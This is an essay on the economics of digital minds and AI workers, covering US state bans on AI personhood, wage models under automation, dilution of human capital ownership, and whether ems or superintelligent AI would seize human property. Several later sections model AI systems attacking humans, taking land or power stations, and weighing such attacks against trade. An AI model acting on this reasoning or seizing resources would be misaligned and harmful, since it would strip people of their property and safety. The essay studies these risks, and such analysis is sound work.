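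Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), which took effect on 1 May 2024, forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in eleven kinds of thing, including artificial intelligence, plants and the weather. The code defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or of another legal person. Those rights include owning property, so the ban presumably covers property ownership. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, is challenging the statute as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), and The Regulatory Review described the case as still pending in June 2026.

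Ohio's bill is the most explicit about property, but it isn't law. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from owning property, including financial accounts and digital assets, and from serving as directors or managers of companies. It defines AI as any software capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions and producing outputs by computation, which would probably cover ems. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists three House committee hearings, the last in November 2025. A year later Thad Claggett, who sponsored the bill and chairs the committee, told reporters that none of the committee's AI bills was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*. Legislators had until mid-December to pass them.

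Elsewhere the results vary:

- **Tennessee** enacted a law in April 2026 under which "person" in the state code does not include AI or any type of machine, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. Its sponsors, in the Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), mentioned candidates in Wyoming and abroad who had tried to run AI systems for public office.
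- **North Dakota** often appears on lists of states with a ban, but *Legislating Nonpersonhood* explains that legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill and left only a general definition of "person".
- **Oklahoma's** House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. It seems to have gone no further, since LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) lists no action after 21 April, and HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that its sponsor hopes to bring back some of his AI proposals.
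- **Missouri's** bill passed a House committee by 10 votes to 0, as the Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769* records, and then died when the session ended, according to the unofficial tracker Ungovr.

The sponsors were mostly thinking about liability. Oklahoma's sponsor, quoted in the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026), wanted to stop people using AI to claim legal standing or avoid accountability. That may be why the bans do little about companies. Corporations remain legal persons, so software that can't own property can still run a company that does. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* cites the legal scholar Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of corporations that AI operates. Ohio's bill would forbid AI to hold the formal posts in a company, but a human director could still approve whatever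 the software recommended.

The Regulatory Review criticises these laws and bills for having no expiry date, no scientific review and no distinction between today's systems and later ones. It suggests a ten-year limit, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. Such a review would help if digital minds had moral claims. It would also give legislators a regular occasion to grant them rights, when there might be billions of them.

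### What a majority amounts to

The fact that humans are outnumbered is very little evidence of how much power they have, because a group's votes and money depend on how much each member has as well as on the group's size. A billion digital workers could have no votes or money at all. If the law gave each of them a hundredth of a vote, they would have ten million votes, and if each could keep a dollar a day, they would have $365 billion a year to spend. Small concessions could therefore shift a lot of power at once, and humans might not be able to reverse them, because digital workers could block a repeal if they held most of the votes. Digital workers wouldn't need anyone's permission to use force, but the outcome would still depend on what they control and whether they act together.

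## Would human work still be worth paying for?

In Hanson's scenario, humans retire because nobody will pay them enough to live on. Caplan agrees on this point. His blog post *What the Future Holds* describes a conversation in which he and Hanson came close to complete agreement, with both expecting wages for humans and robots to fall to subsistence level while humans kept consuming well above it. Economists who have modeled such an economy disagree more. Wages collapse in some of their models and rise forever in others, and human workers can do quite well even when they receive almost none of the total income.

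### Pay, income share and necessity

Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it to human workers. Digital workers then raise output to 10,000, and total human wages rise to 100. If these amounts are adjusted for inflation, the workers can buy two-thirds more than before, but the labour share has fallen from 60 per cent to 1 per cent.

Neither figure shows whether production would stop if humans stopped working. If humans mostly act in plays and serve coffee, a general strike would close the theatres but leave the power stations running. If they include the only people able to repair the grid, a strike could shut down everything, even though the repairers' wages are a tiny part of national income. People whose work isn't necessary can't bargain by withholding it, however well it pays, and a government that doesn't need their work has one less reason to look after them.

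*The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* describes a production function in which labour is unnecessary and its share of income is low, yet wages are high. A simple function of this type is Y = K + √(KL), where Y is output, K is capital and L is human labour. With one unit of labour and 100 of capital, output is 110, and the wage (the extra output per unit from a little more labour) is 5. With 10,000 units of capital, output is 10,100 and the wage is 50, but labour's share of income has fallen from about 4.5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If everybody then stopped working, output would drop by only 1 per cent.

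Almost everything still needs human labour at some stage, as Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch, pointed out in a podcast conversation with Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026. Even a factory that looks fully automated uses machines that people helped to make. Trammell says that capital's share of income along the whole supply chain for American computers and electronics has stayed at around 50 per cent. He expects capital's share to reach 100 per cent for at least some goods, which would be new.

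### The two-dollar ceiling

If a digital worker does a job for $2 an hour, no employer will pay a human more than that to do it equally well. A bookkeeper who earned $30 an hour last year may be just as skilled this year, but her employer can now get the same work done for less.

The ceiling could be higher than $2, because it depends on what the hardware could earn doing other work. If a chip can earn its owner $50 an hour on medical research, the owner won't rent it out for bookkeeping at $2. Patel points out that an H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, even though better chips have since appeared. He attributes this to smarter models, which make an hour on any chip more valuable.

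The value of $2 an hour also depends on prices. If digital workers cut the price of everything to a hundredth, $2 would buy as much as $200 does today. They might well do that for software and clothes, but it would be harder for a flat in a crowded city, since they can't make more land there. A human could therefore earn enough to buy a huge amount of entertainment but still be unable to pay the rent.

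### From rising wages to falling ones

Hanson had modelled the ceiling in 2001, fifteen years before his book came out. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* starts from a standard growth equation, Y = A·Lᵅ·Kᵝ·Mᵞ, where Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital, and the exponents govern how much each input contributes. Ordinary computers make labour more productive. Hanson changes the standard model by letting L include machines that can replace a human worker outright.

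While machines that can do human jobs are too expensive to buy, cheaper computers only help human workers, and wages rise in step with output per person. Once the machines are cheap enough, investors keep buying them until they earn no more than any other computer, and humans in the same jobs have to accept the same pay. If interest rates stay steady, wages then fall as fast as computer prices. Hanson assumes those prices halve every two years, so a wage of $60 an hour at the changeover would be below $2 ten years later. Output meanwhile grows by 45 per cent a year instead of 4.3 per cent, and the wealth of humans who keep a constant share of the capital grows at the same rate.

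In that version, computers become able to replace people in every job at once. Hanson also tries a gradual version, in which computers first take the jobs where people have the smallest advantage. Wages still fall in the end, unless the human advantage in the hardest jobs has no upper limit.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines how long the good phase might last. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform all the tasks humans can. Korinek and Suh divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do each one. As technology improves, machines can do more complex tasks. The tasks complement each other, so doing more of one makes the others more valuable.

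Automation raises wages by making the whole economy more productive, but lowers them by crowding workers into the shrinking set of tasks that only humans can do. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour. Wages climb until machines can do roughly 80 per cent of the tasks, and soon afterwards drop by about 85 per cent. By the time machines can do ten-elevenths of the tasks, workers are no longer scarce. Some have to compete directly with machines, and a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital, even though only humans can do the remaining eleventh of the tasks.

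Building more machines helps workers because the people who do the tasks not yet automated become scarcer relative to machines. Wages therefore depend on how fast capital accumulates relative to automation, which Korinek and Suh simulate in four scenarios.

| Scenario | How fast machines learn the tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2 per cent a year |
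| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, but never all | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

If some tasks always remain for humans, a moderate pace of automation is better for wages than a very slow one. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages grow fastest in the long run when the remaining human tasks shrink by 9 per cent a year, and stop growing when those tasks shrink by 18 per cent a year or more.

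These results get worse if the economy needs something nobody can produce more of, such as minerals. When a tenth of all income goes to such a resource, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour is no longer scarce after 25 years. All these dates come from illustrative numbers and aren't forecasts. But wages can rise for a long time under the same process that later lowers them, so the fall could be hard to see coming.

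### Could wages stay high?

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about wages but a more pessimistic one about everything else. It assumes that AI can do any human job given enough computing power ("compute"), and that the supply of compute grows without limit. The paper separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay at a fixed level while everything else expands. Energy production and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality are probably supplementary.

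AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though humans may do some of it too and may keep some supplementary work to themselves. Either way, a worker's labor is worth at most the compute needed to replace her. Its value is still positive, because the compute she saves can be used for something else.

The labour share still goes to zero, because the number of people is limited and the supply of compute isn't. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹, which would equal a thousand to a hundred thousand brains. If computing capacity reached 10³⁰, eight billion people would account for less than 1 per cent of the total, even on the higher estimate for the brain. Restrepo mentions 10⁵⁴ as a possible long-run figure.

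To show that workers as a group wouldn't lose, he imagines moving a representative 1 per cent of them to a zone without AI, where they produce what they always did. If markets are efficient, the move can't raise total output, so their work outside the zone must be worth at least as much as their work inside it. Total wages therefore can't be lower than before AI.

This guarantee is weaker than it looks because it covers only total wages, so some workers can still lose a great deal. In the formal version, the economy "before AI" also has no computing power, so the guarantee doesn't protect the wages people earn just before AGI arrives. If computers have raised wages a lot by then, wages could fall a long way without breaking the guarantee. Korinek and Suh's basic model has the same feature, since wages after the collapse equal those in an economy with no automation.

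The argument also requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce inputs, which explains much of the difference between Restrepo and Hanson. Restrepo assumes that doubling workers and computers doubles output. In Hanson's numerical example, doubling every input raises output by only about 70 per cent, as might happen if a growing workforce had to share a fixed amount of land. Each additional digital worker then adds less than the one before, and wages keep falling. Restrepo accepts that his zone would have to compete with the AI economy for any other finite resource, but he expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy. Humans can't live without land and energy, so the resources in his exception include those a low-paid worker most needs to buy.

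### Comparative advantage

The principle of comparative advantage is that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because typing would take time away from her legal work. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss the suggestion that an AI would trade with humans for this reason even if it were as far above humans as humans are above ants. They treat Restrepo's paper as a formal version of this suggestion.

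The lawyer needs a secretary because her own time is limited. Suppose instead that anyone can hire another digital worker for $2 an hour, and that in an hour it can draft ten contracts or pack five boxes. A human can draft one contract or pack four boxes. Competition brings the price of packing a box down to 40 cents. The human's comparative advantage is in packing boxes, where he is nearly as productive as the digital worker, so that is the best-paid job available to him. But it pays only $1.60 an hour, which is too little to live on.

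Restrepo explains why trade wouldn't leave any one type of bottleneck work entirely to humans. If AI systems did half of this work and humans did the other half, the AI half would keep expanding while the human half stayed the same size and limited the growth of the whole economy. It would then be worth using compute on the human half too. In trade theory terms, the AI economy is like a very large country that makes both goods itself and sets their prices, and humans are like a small country that has to accept those prices.

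Even the $1.60 figure holds only if employing a human costs the firm nothing beyond the wage. Patel thinks firms will design their production around AI workers that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow. Trammell adds that a human doing the last tenth of a job might lower the quality or speed of the rest. If waiting for the human packer costs the firm more than $1.60 an hour, it won't hire him even if he works for free. Many people with useful skills could therefore find no employer.

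### When buyers want a human

None of this applies if customers are paying specifically for a person to do the work. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind who took part in the same conversation, calls such goods and services the relational sector. He says it includes more than performers such as ballerinas. A doctor, for example, fills in insurance forms, telephones drug companies and talks to patients. AI could take over everything except the talking, and if patients will pay extra to hear a diagnosis from a person, the doctor still has a job.

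In an experiment, Imas and his colleagues asked people how much of their own money they would pay for an art print made by either a person or an AI, depending on the group. When only one copy existed, people valued the human's print much more highly. When there were 500 copies, they offered far less for the human's print, but the number of copies made no difference to what they offered for the AI's. Imas concludes that people were paying for a connection with the artist. The experiment shows a premium for human-made art, but it doesn't show that anyone would pay one for a human dentist or tax adviser. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026), a reprint of an essay by Imas, gives an example from ordinary business, Starbucks, which is hiring more baristas per shop and removing some of its automation.

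Restrepo doubts that the premium for human work would survive a big enough gap in quality. He imagines an AI therapist that equals the best in the world, knows its patient perfectly and never gets tired, and he asks whether a parent would deny a sick child a better diagnosis because it lacked the human touch. Most parents wouldn't, but that is because a diagnosis is valuable mainly for being right, unlike a dinner party or a football match. Restrepo himself expects people to keep working in live performance and hospitality.

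The size of the relational sector depends on whether people run out of things they want from machines. If they do, they will spend the rest of their money on each other, and the labour share could stay high. Trammell expects machines to keep giving people new things to buy, though he says it could go either way. He imagines a Mongolian economist in about 1400, who might have predicted that automation would soon give people all the horses, yoghurt and yurts they could use, and that they would then spend everything on singers. In fact, machines gave people countless new things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. Imas accepts that if the variety of machine-made goods grows fast enough, the labour share goes to zero.

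History also partly supports Imas's argument. In the 1820s the economist David Ricardo feared that machines would destroy the jobs of his day. They did, but they also made goods cheaper, and people spent the savings on services that employed other people. However, most of those services employed people because no machine could provide them. The relational sector can employ people only if customers prefer to pay more for a person even when a machine is available.

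Even a small relational sector could pay well. Suppose people in the economy that produces 10,000 spend 5 per cent of all income on human services. Wages then come to 500, more than eight times the original 60, although the labour share is only 5 per cent. In Hanson's model, wages rise along with output even after machines take over the other jobs, if a small but constant share of output goes to services that only humans can perform.

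Patel observes, however, that human baristas will spend part of their wages on machine-made goods, while no machine will ever buy a coffee for the sake of the barista. The sector would therefore depend on what the owners of capital spend on it. Trammell points out that people who never tire of machine-made goods have more reason to save, so in the long run they would own most of the wealth and largely determine what the economy produces. Baristas' earnings could therefore depend on the tastes of a few very rich people.

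### Employment in 2026

By the middle of 2026, hardly any of this was visible in the job figures. Imas told Patel that you "really have to squint" to see an effect of AI in the latest analysis from Yale's Budget Lab. In software, one of the most exposed industries, he saw more demand for senior engineers, if anything, and hiring of junior developers was still growing, though somewhat below trend. He dismissed graduates' stories of failing to find programming jobs as anecdotal, but job sites have also reported fewer junior openings. He warned that some firms might be laying people off just to look up to date with AI.

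Automating most of a job doesn't have to reduce employment. If a program used to take ten hours of a developer's time and now takes one, firms still need just as many developers as long as they buy ten times as many programs. Demand for software seems to grow a lot as it gets cheaper, but demand for food doesn't, which is why farms needed fewer workers as they became more productive.

Healthy employment figures are weak evidence against a later collapse, because Hanson, like Korinek and Suh, predicts good years before one. A slow decline could also be hard to spot. Telephone operators lost their work to machines between about 1920 and 1940, and according to Imas, most of them found other jobs at lower pay. Imas says nobody has collected the data that would help most, such as how much more people would pay to keep a human in a particular job.

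### Supervising and owning

Caplan's claim about work is narrower than Hanson's. He says only that humans would do little "hands-on" work, so they might still be busy managing the digital workers.

Whether supervision counts as work depends partly on what the person is paid for. A factory owner who spends her mornings reading her managers' plans would still receive her dividends if she stopped, so her income is a return on capital. A safety inspector who stopped inspecting would lose his pay, so he is selling his labour, even though both may supervise with equal care.

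The cost of digital workers limits what humans can earn from supervision, as it does for bookkeeping. If a digital worker can check other digital workers for $2 an hour, no firm will pay a human more to do it unless it needs a human for some reason other than skill. Imas gives lawyers as an example. Clients want somebody who will take responsibility for the work and whom they can fire, and the law requires a licence. Korinek and Suh call jobs that a society reserves for humans, such as priest and judge, "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

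Trammell thinks such rules would be temporary, because more efficient political systems run by AI would probably out-compete those that require human legislators and judges. He gives no timetable, and voters whose wages depended on the rules would have a strong reason to keep them. But keeping everybody employed would take a great many rules. If each person supervised a thousand workers' worth of output, as in Anthropic's scenario, a country with 100 million supervisors would need a use for the output of 100 billion workers.

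An owner who appoints a digital manager and reads one report a year does very little work by any definition. Her income doesn't depend on her work, and Hanson and Caplan both rely on this kind of income in arguing that humans would live well above subsistence.

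## Could humans keep owning most of the capital?

In Hanson's scenario, humans start the em era owning everything, and their retirement depends on how much of it they keep. They could lose ground through dilution or expropriation. Dilution is a fall in their share of all wealth, which can happen even while they get richer. Expropriation is somebody taking their property by force or by changing the law.

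### How ownership leaks away

In a 2024 essay, Beren Millidge argues that humans would lose most of their share even if everybody obeyed the law.

One reason humans might not keep owning most of the capital is that the most valuable kinds of capital change over time. A family that owns a lot of farmland may find a century later that the best assets are railways and steel mills, which it doesn't own. Millidge thinks the landed aristocracy declined partly for this reason during the Industrial Revolution. The next valuable assets might include AI systems, computing power and digital minds, and the people who own most of today's houses and shares won't automatically own those.

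People could try to keep their share of capital by owning a little of everything. An index fund does this for large listed companies, but in a period of rapid change, most of the growth comes from new companies that aren't listed yet. Millidge points out that even in Silicon Valley today, nobody can invest in every startup. Some startups also need so little money that their founders never have to sell much of the company to outsiders.

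Owners also find it hard to charge the full value of what they own. Suppose humans own all the computers and rent them to AI agents that keep whatever they earn beyond the rent. In an hour of computing, agent A could earn $10, agent B $7 and agent C $5. An owner who knew this would charge each agent the full amount and collect $22. If she can't tell the agents apart, she has to set one price, and $5 brings in the most, $15, since all three will pay it. The agents keep the other $7, which they can save to buy their own computers. Millidge expects the share that owners fail to collect to be large in a fast-changing economy, because nobody knows in advance what a new business will be worth.

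Fast growth makes this matter more because nearly all the wealth in an economy that has grown 4,000-fold is new. A group's share therefore depends almost entirely on how much of that new wealth it captured.

The point about startups may not fit AI very well. A website needs little capital, but a company that trains large AI systems needs data centres, and whoever pays for those can demand a large stake. Millidge himself expects capital to be scarce during the transition and to earn high returns. This would slow the decline in humans' share of capital but wouldn't stop it.

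### How fast the share would shrink

In Millidge's example, newcomers gain 1 per cent of the value in each "round" of growth, so the original owners' share shrinks geometrically. Taken literally, this multiplies the human share by 0.99 every round, which halves it in about 69 rounds.

That calculation subtracts 1 per cent of everything humans own, including their old wealth, but the mechanisms above apply only to new wealth. Suppose humans own all of an economy worth 100, which then doubles to 200. If they lose 1 per cent of the new 100, they own 199 out of 200, or 99.5 per cent. Their share is multiplied by 0.995 at each doubling, so it takes about 138 doublings to halve.

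A leak of 1 per cent is also very small. Millidge guesses that incumbents today probably capture less than half of new value, though he gives no data. If half of the new wealth leaks, humans own 150 out of 200 after one doubling. Each doubling multiplies their share by 0.75, so after five doublings they own 24 per cent.

Hanson's em era lasts a year or two, and the economy doubles monthly, so there would be 12 to 24 doublings.

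| New wealth that leaks | Human share after 12 doublings | Human share after 24 doublings | Human wealth after 12 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 94 per cent | 89 per cent | 3,900 times the original |
| 10 per cent | 54 per cent | 29 per cent | 2,200 times the original |
| 50 per cent | 3 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 130 times the original |

For humans to keep a majority, the leak would have to stay below about 11 per cent through 12 doublings, or about 6 per cent through 24. Hanson's claim that humans could own most of the em world "for a while" is therefore plausible only if humans capture new wealth much better than Millidge thinks incumbents do today.

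The number of doublings matters here, not the number of years. Five doublings take five months in Hanson's scenario but 75 years at the world economy's present pace. In a slow transition to AI workers, voters and governments would have decades to notice and respond to the trend.

Even in the bottom row of the table, humans are 130 times richer after 12 doublings than they were at the start. Millidge likewise argues that people could live in great abundance while their share shrinks toward zero. Land is an exception if its price rises as fast as the economy grows. After 12 doublings, land would then cost about 4,000 times as much, so people who were 130 times richer could afford only 3 per cent of the land they could have bought at the start.

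### Living on the returns

So far the calculation assumes that humans reinvest everything they earn. Retirees don't, since they have to live on something.

At the present pace of growth, people could lose more of their share of the world's wealth by spending their returns than through any leak of wealth. Suppose wealth doubles every 15 years for people who reinvest all their returns. A retired couple who spend all of theirs keep the same wealth, but their share of the world's wealth halves every 15 years. After 75 years, their heirs have about 3 per cent of the couple's original share.

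In Hanson's scenario, spending hardly matters if people keep their present tastes. Someone who has $100,000 and doubles it every month could spend $5,000 a month, which would use up 5 per cent of the first month's return and almost none of the twelfth. Spending would matter a great deal if it grew with people's wealth. Suppose humans own 99 per cent of the capital and spend half of every return, while AI systems own 1 per cent and reinvest everything. The AI systems would own more than half after their wealth had doubled 16 times, even if none of the humans' wealth passed to them.

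### Who would receive the leak?

The aristocrats in Millidge's example lost their share to industrialists, who were also human. Whether humanity as a whole loses its share in a similar shift depends on whether the new owners are human.

If AI systems can own property, they can save and invest what they earn, as agents A and B did above. If the law forbids them to own property, as Ohio's bill would, anyone who gets rich by founding a new AI company will be a person or a company that people own. The original owners might then lose nearly everything, but all the capital would still belong to humans, though perhaps to very few.

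A law barring AI systems from owning property could have gaps. Two AI-run companies that bought each other's shares might end up with no human owner, if company law allowed it. A person could also own assets on paper but always follow an AI system's recommendations about them. And one country could let AI systems own property while its neighbours did not.

Anton Korinek, one of the economists who modelled the collapse in wages, describes a different way for humans to lose out in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Darden School of Business). He treats both humans and machines as entities that absorb scarce resources, and he regards companies such as Google and Facebook as the clearest examples of artificially intelligent agents so far. He counts the $20 billion that tech companies spent on server farms in 2018 as resources going to the machines. But people own the shares in these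 companies, so the spending didn't reduce human ownership. Humans could hold every share in the world while most of the world's output went into running computers.

Ems are harder to keep from owning capital than AI systems are, if the law lets ems keep their wages. Each em could save very little on near-subsistence wages, but there would be a huge number of ems. In the earlier example, ems earn 600 of a total income of 1,000 and human owners get the other 400. If ems save 2 per cent of their wages and the owners reinvest half of their income, ems put aside 12 and the owners 200, so ems receive nearly 6 per cent of the new wealth. If this pattern continued, and ems also reinvested half of what their capital earned, humans would own only about half of all wealth after it had doubled 24 times.

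### Pensioners, ems and Caplan's 40 per cent

Dilution would leave humans with a smaller share of a much larger stock of capital, but expropriation could leave them with nothing. Hanson hopes that ems would not seize human property, just as workers today do not seize pensioners' savings.

In a passage that Caplan quotes in his Econlib review, Hanson gives two reasons why workers don't seize retirees' savings. Doing so would threaten the legal, financial and political systems that workers rely on, and workers have many personal ties to retirees. He thinks ems may leave humans' savings alone for the same reasons, provided that they share those systems with humans and keep up their ties to them. He makes a similar argument about robots in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* on Overcoming Bias, on the condition that they become powerful gradually and respect the law at every step.

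Workers also have reason to protect pensions because they expect to draw one themselves. Hanson concedes that no em expects to become human. But ems would also hope to retire, and retired ems would be vulnerable in much the same ways as retired humans, so working ems might not want to set a precedent for taking retirees' wealth.

The argument about personal ties is weaker, because an em running at the typical speed lives through about 83 years in a calendar month. Its affection for human relatives would have to last a lifetime in which it heard very little from them.

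Caplan's objection is also about speed. One human year contains millennia of em experience and therefore many generations of ems. He calculates that if each generation has only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year is around 40 per cent.

This requires about 100 generations a year, since 0.995 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.61. At the typical speed, ems get 1,000 years of experience in a calendar year, so each generation would last only ten of those years. If generations lasted 25 years, there would be 40 of them, and the risk would fall to about 18 per cent, which is still alarming for anyone who hopes to be retired for decades.

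Caplan also assumes that the generations are independent, each with the same 0.5 per cent risk. Suppose instead there is a 10 per cent chance that ems are the sort who would seize property, with a 5 per cent chance of doing so in each generation, and a 90 per cent chance that they never would. The risk from the first generation is still 0.5 per cent, but the risk over 100 generations is only about 10 per cent, because ems who have left humans alone for centuries are probably not the sort who seize property. Independence seems especially doubtful for ems because most would be copies of the same few hundred people, and some could live through the whole period.

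The risk could also rise from one generation to the next, as ems grew stronger and fewer of them remembered being human. A risk of 0.5 per cent per generation is also very low by human standards. If generations last 25 years, that is one expropriation every 5,000 years, and no human legal system has survived that long. Caplan's starting figure may therefore favour Hanson, even though his multiplication is too simple.

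In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson didn't dispute the calculation, but wrote that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry" and that he could offer few guarantees. Caplan, in his second Econlib post, told him to forget about guarantees and say whether the argument was wrong, and if so why. Hanson later admitted a risk of up to 30 per cent, which brought their positions fairly close together.

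### Would docile ems leave property alone?

Caplan's 40 per cent applies to human-like ems, but he expects robot-like ones. In a postscript to his Econlib review, he writes that these would be "heavily selected for docility" and would pose no serious threat even in the long run. He therefore hopes the age of em comes, although he thinks it astronomically unlikely.

Hanson agrees that employers would prefer hard-working and cooperative people, but he expects the effect to be modest. He notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. Workers in rich countries today also put up with far more ranking and command than most foragers would have tolerated. People have varied a great deal in how much they work and obey while remaining recognisably human, and he expects the same of ems. When Caplan referred him to the economics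 of slavery, Hanson read up on it and still could not find a reason for ems to be so docile that they lacked human personalities, according to his summary quoted on Overcoming Bias.

Human owners only need ems not to steal from them, so ems can still have personalities. Plenty of ambitious and argumentative people have never stolen anything, and an employer could select for honesty without giving up much initiative. But nearly all ems would have to be honest, and they would have to stay honest through a thousand years of experience that none of the humans they were copied from ever had.

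Docile ems could also be dangerous, because an em that obeys whoever employs it will help its employer rob other people if told to. Although such ems would never seize humanity's property on their own initiative, they would make it much easier for a few humans to seize everyone else's.

### Law instead of good character

Selecting for character helps less with AI systems, because they have no human original to select. Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* (Overcoming Bias, 2009) had already suggested a protection that doesn't depend on character.

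Hanson asks readers to imagine that they have to leave their country and choose another to retire in. They would look for people they like, low prices and protection from theft. Nobody would look for a place where the inhabitants were stupid and sickly, and few people would consult an international survey of values. Hanson thought two groups had missed this point when they considered robots. Most of the undergraduates in a class he questioned wanted future robots to be weak, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. At a workshop around the same time, two dozen experts mostly agreed that the important thing was to give robots the right values.

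Hanson argues that when robots are vastly more capable than humans, humans will be in the position of those retirees. They will need robots to respect their property, and he thinks robots could do so for a long time if they use the same law to keep the peace among themselves. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, published on Overcoming Bias, he adds that humans already rely on trade, contracts, law and treaties to live alongside people who look, talk and act differently.

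A commenter under the 2009 post asked why engineers who could build robots to value obeying the law wouldn't give them other good values as well. Hanson's proposal avoids this objection only if robots have reasons of their own to obey the law. The comparison with retirement abroad also has an important flaw, because a retiree who picks a badly governed country can usually move to another, whereas humans surrounded by lawless robots would have nowhere else to go.

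### Why trade may not protect the weaker side

The LessWrong post *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, which responds to Hanson, starts from the idea that, at first glance, a powerful creature gains from taking someone's property if the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, is greater than the value of anything the owner might produce with it.

Suppose a human owns a field and grows food worth $5,000 a year, which she trades with an AI system. Both sides gain from this trade, as comparative advantage predicts. But the AI system could earn $100,000 a year by covering the field with solar panels, so it would gain more by taking the field unless taking it cost at least $95,000 a year.

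In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that trade won't save humanity from superintelligences, because comparative advantage assumes that both parties and their labour continue to exist whatever happens. Superintelligences are AI systems far more capable than any human. Comparative advantage did not keep horses alive after cars arrived, because a horse's work wasn't always worth the price of its hay. Nor did it mean that Europeans could always gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land.

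Yudkowsky is answering people who expect superintelligences to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If superintelligences surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, they would have to give up that fraction of the sunlight to leave a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault can afford it, but he won't send the money unless he wants to.

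If this is right, dilution doesn't make humans safe. Superintelligences would gain little by taking the property of a group that owned only 0.1 per cent of the world, but they might still take it if they had to spend even less to do so.

The comparison with Arnault, who doesn't send strangers $77, treats sunlight for Earth as a gift. If humans have a right to that sunlight, though, superintelligences that kept it for themselves would be taking something that belongs to humans. Arnault doesn't rob strangers of $77, but he also faces police and courts that he can't overpower. No one would be strong enough to enforce the law against superintelligences, so human property would be safe only if they had some reason to uphold the law themselves.

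### Giving AI systems something to lose

An AI system has little reason to defend property rights if it can't own anything. Salib and Goldstein (2026) write in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under current law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If the system made a deal, the other party could refuse to pay, and the system's owner could take its earnings or delete it.

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, model what might happen between humans and AI systems that are as capable as people and have their own goals. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack even though both would prefer peace.

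A treaty wouldn't solve this, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. An AI system could then invent a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked, and an ordinary court could enforce a deal of that size. Each deal gives each side a payoff of only 3, but they can keep making deals as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than it could have gained by attacking.

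| | AI systems attack | AI systems keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| **Humans keep trading** | Humans 0, AI systems 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

In this new game, a side that expects the other to keep trading does best by trading too. But a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking, since it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Contract rights therefore make peace possible but don't guarantee it, and suspicion alone could start a war.

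Both sides also have to be very patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later payoffs less than immediate ones). They say that including it would generally just mean that it takes more deals for peace to be the better choice. But if each deal counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, the payoffs from trade never total more than 3,000, however long the trading lasts. The numbers are only illustrative, but impatience could remove the reason for peace altogether.

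Salib and Goldstein admit that their solution fails if humans have nothing to sell. AI systems could buy land and other resources from humans, but only until the humans had sold them all. After that, peace depends on human labour being worth something to AI systems. Salib and Goldstein think it could keep its value for a long time if AI systems are short of computer chips, because humans don't consume chips. If AI systems are short of energy, they would do better to seize the power stations and let humans "starve in the dark". Hanson's retirees live off what they own and sell no labour, so this theory implies that they would be in danger as soon as they retired.

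### Could property rights protect people who do no work?

In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Guive Assadi also wants AI systems to own property, but his argument doesn't require human labour to have any value. He says that if a group of AI systems robbed humans, every AI system would have to wonder whether it was next. With nobody's property secure, others would stop working and investing, and even an AI system that had kept its money would find little left to buy.

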